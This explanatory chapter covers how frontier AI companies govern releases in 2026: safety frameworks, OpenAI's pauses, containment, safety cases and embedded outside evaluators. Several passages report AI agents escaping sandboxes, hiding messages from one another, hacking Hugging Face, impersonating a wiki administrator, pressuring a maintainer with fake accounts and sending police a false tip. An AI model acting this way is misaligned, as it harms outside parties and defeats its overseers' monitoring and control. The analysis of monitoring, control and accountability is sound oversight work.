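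Customers or an antitrust authority might argue that public statements like these amount to an illegal agreement between competitors. The companies could reply that each executive was giving an opinion on public policy, and that having similar opinions is not the same as making an agreement.

A signal to rivals can look much like an invitation to collude. When an executive says "we would slow down if the others did", the statement may reassure rivals and make a race safer, but a company that wanted to avoid competing, at its customers' expense, could say the same thing. Economists use similar mathematics for both situations, since cartels also hold together when each member expects the others to retaliate if it breaks the agreement.

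Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept safety as a reason to restrict competition. An agreement on how to test AI models would probably be easier to defend than one on release dates, because companies could still compete to pass the tests first.

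Governments could support safety agreements between companies by exempting them from antitrust law. Supporters of an exemption could point to the race models, in which companies would all prefer to be careful but fail to be when each acts alone. Opponents could reply that an exemption would let the largest companies decide how much competition they face. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. However, a slowdown does not always benefit the leader. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that starts to pace itself lets its rival catch up.

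Governments could avoid much of the dispute by setting the limits themselves. Companies would then obey a rule instead of making a private agreement, and they would have to answer to a regulator for how they followed it. Bueno de Mesquita observes that companies may sincerely want such rules, because a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. They may also want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so a regulator would have to check whether each limit reduces risk or mainly protects the companies that asked for it.

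## Which arrangements inside a company can delay or stop a release?

Where no regulator sets limits, only people inside the company can delay a model's release for more tests. Frontier AI companies have written danger thresholds and set up safety committees and reviews for this purpose. These arrangements differ most in whether the people who run them can block a release or only advise the person who decides.

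Outsiders can usually find out that an arrangement exists, because companies publish their policies. They have a much harder time learning whether it ever changed a decision, because companies rarely publish minutes of the meetings where someone objected. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are among the few cases where outsiders know enough to try to tell whether an arrangement changed the decision.

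### Thresholds set in advance

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

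The framework defines the levels separately for different dangers. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

A company that sets a threshold early decides what counts as too dangerous before it knows which product that decision will delay. This could help because, as the psychological experiments described earlier suggest, people reason more openly before they have a position to defend. Even with a threshold, evaluators could honestly disagree about how many systems count as "many", and the company still has to judge when it has minimised a risk sufficiently.

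Most harms also fall outside these policies. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes frameworks as covering selected large-scale risks to public safety and national security. A chatbot could give teenagers dangerous dieting advice without crossing any threshold.

### Who can refuse?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A product team therefore has to satisfy people outside the team, but the advisory group cannot stop a release if top leadership disagrees.

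Companies have a reason not to give safety staff a veto. Someone who is blamed for accidents but never for delays will tend to block releases too often. In the earlier release example, such a person might insist on tests costing $20 million to remove $10 million of expected harm. An executive who answers for both accidents and delays can weigh them better, provided that others question the executive as persistently about accidents as about revenue. A company could also let executives overrule the safety group but require them to send the board their reasons in writing.

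The board committee has more formal power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight body, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

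Directors can delay a release only if they hear about it. If they rely on the executives who want to launch for information, they may see a short summary a few days beforehand, when a delay is most expensive. A committee that hears directly from the people who ran the tests is much better placed to object.

### One model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives a detailed account.

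| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees doing ordinary work | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation |

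*The stages in OpenAI's process, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.*

Suppose OpenAI has just started training a new model. It does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on containment. The model works in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, inside a virtual machine on a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. Monitoring systems check everything the model produces, and if they detect that it has reached the internet, they alert the security staff and automatically stop the job.

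Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays past coding sessions to see how the model would have behaved. Other tests measure how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down.

The review before staff use deserves as much attention as the one before public release. Even before its public release, a model that passes the first review can read internal messages and affect the systems OpenAI uses to build other models. A company that reviewed only its public releases would miss these risks.

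Before release, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations and automated attacks, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also uses outside testers. Staff re-examine the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use. After release, they search for customers who misuse the model, including those who spread their activity over several accounts.

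OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations about releases. According to 日本時事新聞, it *may* examine the decisions at each stage, so a model could apparently move forward without the group looking at it. The group has more power over disclosure. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish a safety incident, and if people disagree, the group decides whether to publish it.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the decision

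Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors.

The trust has considerable power, because trustees who lost confidence in the company's approach to safety could change the board over time. They would find it much harder to stop a model due for release within days, since their role is to choose directors rather than approve releases.

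Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no body like Anthropic's trust that can replace the directors at the top.

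OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind agree that safeguards should become stricter as models become more capable, but they differ in who could overrule a chief executive determined to launch. At OpenAI, a board committee could. At Anthropic, the board could, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of its members. At DeepMind, the management and board of its much larger parent company, Alphabet, could.

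### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case requires the team that wants to release a model to explain why it is safe enough. If the team cannot, the company delays the release, even if nobody has found a fault. In an ordinary release meeting, by contrast, the person who wants more tests often has to prove that something is wrong.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

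The arithmetic in a safety case can be dangerously persuasive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model escapes its sandbox in 1% of training runs and that monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. But suppose that half of the escapes exploit a flaw that also disables the monitoring. The chance is then

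0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.00525,

or about 1 in 190. The company has the same two safeguards, but the risk is ten times as high.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and keep separate AI agents apart. The models got around both barriers through a single internal service used for downloading software components. They left messages for one another in its files and used it to reach the internet. A safety case that treated the barriers as independent would have been wrong about both.

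A team can also fill a safety case with evidence chosen to support the launch. Someone who does not need the launch to succeed therefore has to review the safety case, starting early enough for the team to change its plans.

### Risk teams and internal auditors

Large companies often separate the people who run a safeguard from those who judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A third group, internal auditors, checks whether the company followed its own rules. They usually report to a board committee so that the managers they audit cannot suppress the findings.

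For example, an engineer may run the software that monitors models, and a risk team may decide that it catches enough misbehaviour. An auditor would compare the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones. This check would have been useful at OpenAI, which disclosed in August 2026 that it had not monitored every training run that used tools. The company had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, which may have been reasonable, but an auditor could have told the board how many runs were not monitored.

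Auditors can rarely stop a launch themselves, but they can influence it if the board treats unresolved findings as a reason to wait. If the board never does, its audit reports will soon contain little of substance.

It is disputed whether OpenAI still has an independent team assessing risk. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different senior people now handle different risks.

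Constantin argued that no single team still held "the whole picture". That could matter for a model that is slightly worrying in several areas at once, although a head of safety who receives all the reports could combine them. Outsiders would learn more by finding out whether Jain can hold back a model than whether the old team still exists.

### Paying people for safety

A company can also link bonuses or promotions to safety. Microsoft announced a similar policy for computer security in 2024, making part of its senior leaders' pay depend on meeting security goals. There is little public evidence on whether such incentives have changed any decision to release an AI model.

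Simple arithmetic suggests that the design of the bonus matters a great deal. Suppose a product lead earns $50,000 for launching this quarter and would lose $200,000 after a disaster. Further tests would delay the launch until next quarter and cut the risk of disaster from 2% to 1%. By testing, the lead gives up $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of

0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000.

The penalty would have to exceed $5 million before the lead would gain financially from testing, and few employees could pay that much. The company could more easily use process accountability, withholding the launch bonus until the agreed tests are complete.

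The lead might then argue for easier tests, so somebody else should choose them. A bonus that falls with every reported incident would be worse, because the easiest way to protect it is to report fewer incidents. Promotions can also undo the effect of a bonus scheme. If the people who launch the most products are promoted fastest, employees will notice, whatever the scheme rewards.

### OpenAI's August pause

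The July test was the first serious trial of OpenAI's rules. After reaching the internet, the models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review at public release could not have prevented it.

In early August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

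| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped some research uses of its frontier models after the Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Announced that it was pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
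| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another containment failure |

*OpenAI's main decisions to stop or resume work, from its own announcements and the account by 日本時事新聞.*

The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical threshold until it worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, the company stopped specific work because of a result that its policy had identified in advance as a warning sign. According to Fortune (2026), it had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons. The pause is reasonable evidence that the threshold changed a decision.

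It is less clear that the threshold caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune), but wrote two weeks later that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its defences. Either event alone might have been enough, or a worrying test result might have led to a much smaller response if the company had not just been publicly embarrassed.

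The pause was partial. Astra work that met the new security rules continued, and OpenAI moved safety research into the approved environments first. This may have been sensible, since a total stop would also have halted tests the company needed. But it shows that a company can announce a pause while some of the work continues. OpenAI announced that Astra was definitely Critical on the same day that it announced its safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders never saw the company hold back a confirmed Critical model because the safeguards did not yet exist.

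OpenAI said the restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. It also postponed parts of Astra's development and release. Its August announcements did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee had asked for the restrictions or the delays. The pauses are therefore better evidence that the threshold can delay a release than that either body can.

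### What persuaded OpenAI to release Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the decision to go ahead. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests, based on the July attack, where a model could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did not try in any of them.

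These are large improvements, but neither result settles how much risk is acceptable. About one forbidden request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The real figure could be much lower, because separate filters check requests and OpenAI can investigate suspicious accounts. It could also be higher if attackers are more skilled than the testers. Results from the traps may also be misleading, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

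OpenAI judged that these protections together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers. The framework did not stop the release, but it gave OpenAI a reason to delay it and restrict the product. A framework that could only approve or block a release would probably be easier to ignore.

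### The September pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run, another agent got past its network restrictions. While working on a training task that involved searching for information, it sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent points in the network.

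Monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours after that. Under the procedure it had described in August, staff who received a highest-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was highest-priority, they took far longer than the procedure allowed.

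In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a faster, central system for stopping jobs, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts output if it fails itself, and it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs. This solves a real engineering problem, but it would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came from people deciding whether to intervene. A company that wants faster stops must also assure employees that they won't be penalized for halting an expensive job because of a false alarm.

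The September pause is strong evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop important work, but weaker evidence for review in advance, because the company acted after an agent had escaped. Containment remained difficult afterwards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company's own attacking models escaped virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. It is better for OpenAI to find these routes itself, and doing so gave its staff specific faults to repair.

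Companies find it harder to act on warnings before an incident, because there is no visible disaster to justify a delay. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models first hacked into other organisations, and that executives dismissed those concerns. If that report is right, people at the company had the relevant information but could not get executives to act on it.

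### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, a stricter commitment than most of its competitors had made. It removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the less careful developers could set the pace.

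In the previous section's race example, the risk of disaster was 21% with one careful company and one hasty one. If the careful company drops out, the hasty one always wins and the risk rises to 25%. A lone pause can therefore make the world less safe if the company that pauses really is the careful one.

The best reply to Anthropic's argument is probably that its old promise applied to a situation in which it could no longer control its own models. A company in that position is hard to describe as the careful competitor. If its model were as dangerous as its rival's, dropping out would leave the risk unchanged at 25%.

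Another objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. Rivals and governments that see a company drop such a promise have less reason to rely on its next one. Anthropic could have replaced its promise with a conditional pledge like the one in the previous section, though any one rival could then have kept the whole field from pausing by refusing to pause itself.

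The two companies' behaviour in August fits their written policies. OpenAI paused some work a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, though no rule required it to. Removing the promise left the company free to slow down whenever it chose, but took away a standard outsiders could use to object when it chose not to.

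### When a company breaks or rewrites its own rules

A company that writes its own framework can usually rewrite it. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, in the same post that described its first pause. The revision could make the rules stricter, since the existing ones paid little attention to accidents during training. The timing is still a concern, because companies learn how much a rule constrains them when it first applies, which is also when they have the most reason to change it.

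California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now allows the state to fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

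These duties turn a voluntary promise into something closer to accountability, since an outside forum can ask questions and impose a penalty. They may also encourage companies to promise less, because vague commitments are hard to break and lawyers who expect fines will flag specific ones. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which are the ones it can change most freely.

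### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

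One arrangement has four layers of oversight. The first consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

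This division of work is sensible because the people who run a safeguard would not be the only ones judging it, and problems could be reported to the directors. But as Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires a company to name someone who can stop a release. A committee could receive a report of a serious fault, order a repair and let the launch go ahead in the meantime.

The accord contains no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine or the loss of permission to operate. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting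 responsibility.

Even without penalties, the accord could help people who already have some power. A director can ask why the company has no internal audit team when its chief executive signed a document calling for one, and an investor can ask to see the committee's terms of reference. How much they learn will depend on whether the companies publish anything about the findings. OpenAI signed the accord nine days into its September pause, so the accord did not cause that pause.

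## Can outside evaluators and employees hold a company to account?

Directors, regulators and the public mostly judge an AI company's safety from what its managers tell them. Managers can mislead them without lying, by choosing which figures to publish. Outside evaluators and employees can supply the missing information, but only if they have access to it and feel free to report it.

### What a company's own report can leave out

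In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It gave a longer, private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

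The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This outside judgment matters because Anthropic otherwise decides for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds.

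An earlier Anthropic report, from February, drew on a survey of employees about their use of the company's models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but it had not given the justification that accountability in Bovens's sense requires.

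Employees may know things that evaluators don't, such as which test a team skipped or what an executive said when someone asked for another week. Evaluators might have known where to look for problems if they had been able to talk to the OpenAI staff whose early concerns executives reportedly dismissed.

### What Anthropic offered METR

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with much the same access to an AI company as its staff have. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company have embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to having them whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

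On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

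Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can instead read the information in private and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, but the evaluators have less to gain from a launch than the company does.

A study that METR began in August shows how much this arrangement can leave out. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They looked at data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they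 analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

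Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason as well as a good commercial one, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more. A second group of evaluators, perhaps from a government institute, could read the full version and report whether the redactions were justified.

### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

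OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, but it once controlled what they published much more tightly. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts show that it also treated testers' own work on unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. Testers needed written permission to publish a damaging result about such a model.

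In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would do the work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
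- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two organizations' terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
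|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risks, safety practices and incidents | Whether models subvert oversight | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
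| What evaluators can say about limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions |

*Terms of three arrangements in late 2026. The scope and length of METR's work at Anthropic follow Amodei's September commitment, and the last entry for METR follows its published reviews of Anthropic.*

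These are improvements on the 2025 contracts, particularly the right to explain what is missing. But they don't give assessors the access an employee has, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

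Apollo can freely talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under another rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

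There is a case for these rules, because an employee may repeat a rumour or not know that another team fixed a fault last month, and a company shouldn't have to see every such remark in print. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. But an employee who wants to report that a manager hid a test result probably won't if the evaluator has to tell the company first.

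Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. If Transluce had found something alarming in an internal model like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, the public would not have learned of it from Transluce's report.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can also bring disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This may be the most useful term in any of these agreements, because it lets evaluators reach people with power over a release without going through the executives who want to launch it.

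### Waiting to publish, and being asked to leave

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what evaluators find before they publish it. This is good practice for security flaws, since publishing early would help attackers. It is harder to defend when the finding concerns a model that is about to launch. If evaluators agreed to wait 30 days and OpenAI planned to release the model in ten, customers would start using it before they could read about its faults. To avoid this, the evaluators could ask OpenAI to postpone the launch until they had published, or at least warn the board committee at once.

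Either company could stop inviting evaluators. OpenAI's pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI and Transluce have not settled the details of the fuller assessment they intend to carry out in early 2027. Anthropic's arrangement has no announced end, but it is voluntary. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

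METR has some bargaining power. Anthropic announced the arrangement so publicly that ending it after a critical report would embarrass the company, and METR could also embarrass it by withdrawing. That threat is strongest while journalists are paying attention. Once press coverage fades, a company might let an agreement lapse with few people noticing.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with ties as close as some of these. But the field is small, and few people understand frontier models and have never worked or socialised with those who build them. METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic.

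Financial ties are easier to deal with than friendships. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI has to approve the Transluce employees who take part. Screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but evaluators who want to be approved again next year may hesitate to displease OpenAI. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

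In the psychological experiments described earlier, people reasoned best when they expected questions from a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. A METR team that arrives with its own questions may have this effect on Anthropic's staff even if it never publishes anything. The effect could fade as staff get to know the evaluators, which is a reason to replace some of them every year or two.

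### How the agent incidents became public

After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders got an unusually good look inside OpenAI, beginning with a company statement within weeks. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and it brought in METR to investigate, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. METR published a detailed report about a month later, in late August. OpenAI published its own longer account on 26 August, according to the list of posts in OpenAI's *Security*.

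Outside testers could hardly have caught the problem beforehand, because they usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which nobody can learn by testing the models alone.

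OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. By late May, its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were impersonating one of the wiki's administrators. This became public only in early September, and Techdirt reported that OpenAI seemed to have known for months. The delay may be because fewer people watch an old wiki. Hugging Face is a well-known AI company with its own records of what happened on its servers, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep a break-in there quiet. If this explanation is right, a company will be most forthcoming about incidents that others would have exposed anyway, and evaluators are most needed for the rest.

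A third incident became known through an outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a test by the institute in July, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Because the institute had run the test, it had its own records and published its own report. Anthropic published an assessment in October that called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither organisation had to rely on the other's account of what had happened.

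Anthropic was the main source for its other October disclosure. On 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken actions it should not have taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

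| Incident in 2026 | First public account | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, in July | METR's investigation |
| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | Early September, months after the events | The wiki's own pages |
| Anthropic model misbehaves in a UK government test | The AI Security Institute | The institute's records |
| Anthropic models act on real websites | Anthropic, in October | Any records the websites kept |

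*How outsiders learned of four incidents.*

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing incidents that many of the affected organisations might never have noticed. Nobody outside the company can tell how complete its list is. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's incident records could check by taking a random sample of serious alerts and seeing whether Anthropic had disclosed those its policy required it to disclose.

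### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan reports the accounts of both the company and the researchers, who agree on little beyond the fact of the dismissals.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It had given much the same reason in a statement covered by CBS News in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI did not publicly say what information they had mishandled.

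The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving details, although "talking to METR" was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

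Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company is entitled to protect secrets that rivals or attackers could use. A company can also enforce a rule against its critics while ignoring violations by others. To decide between the accounts, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. METR could say whether it had received anything outside its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish this evidence, but it could show the evidence to someone both sides trusted.

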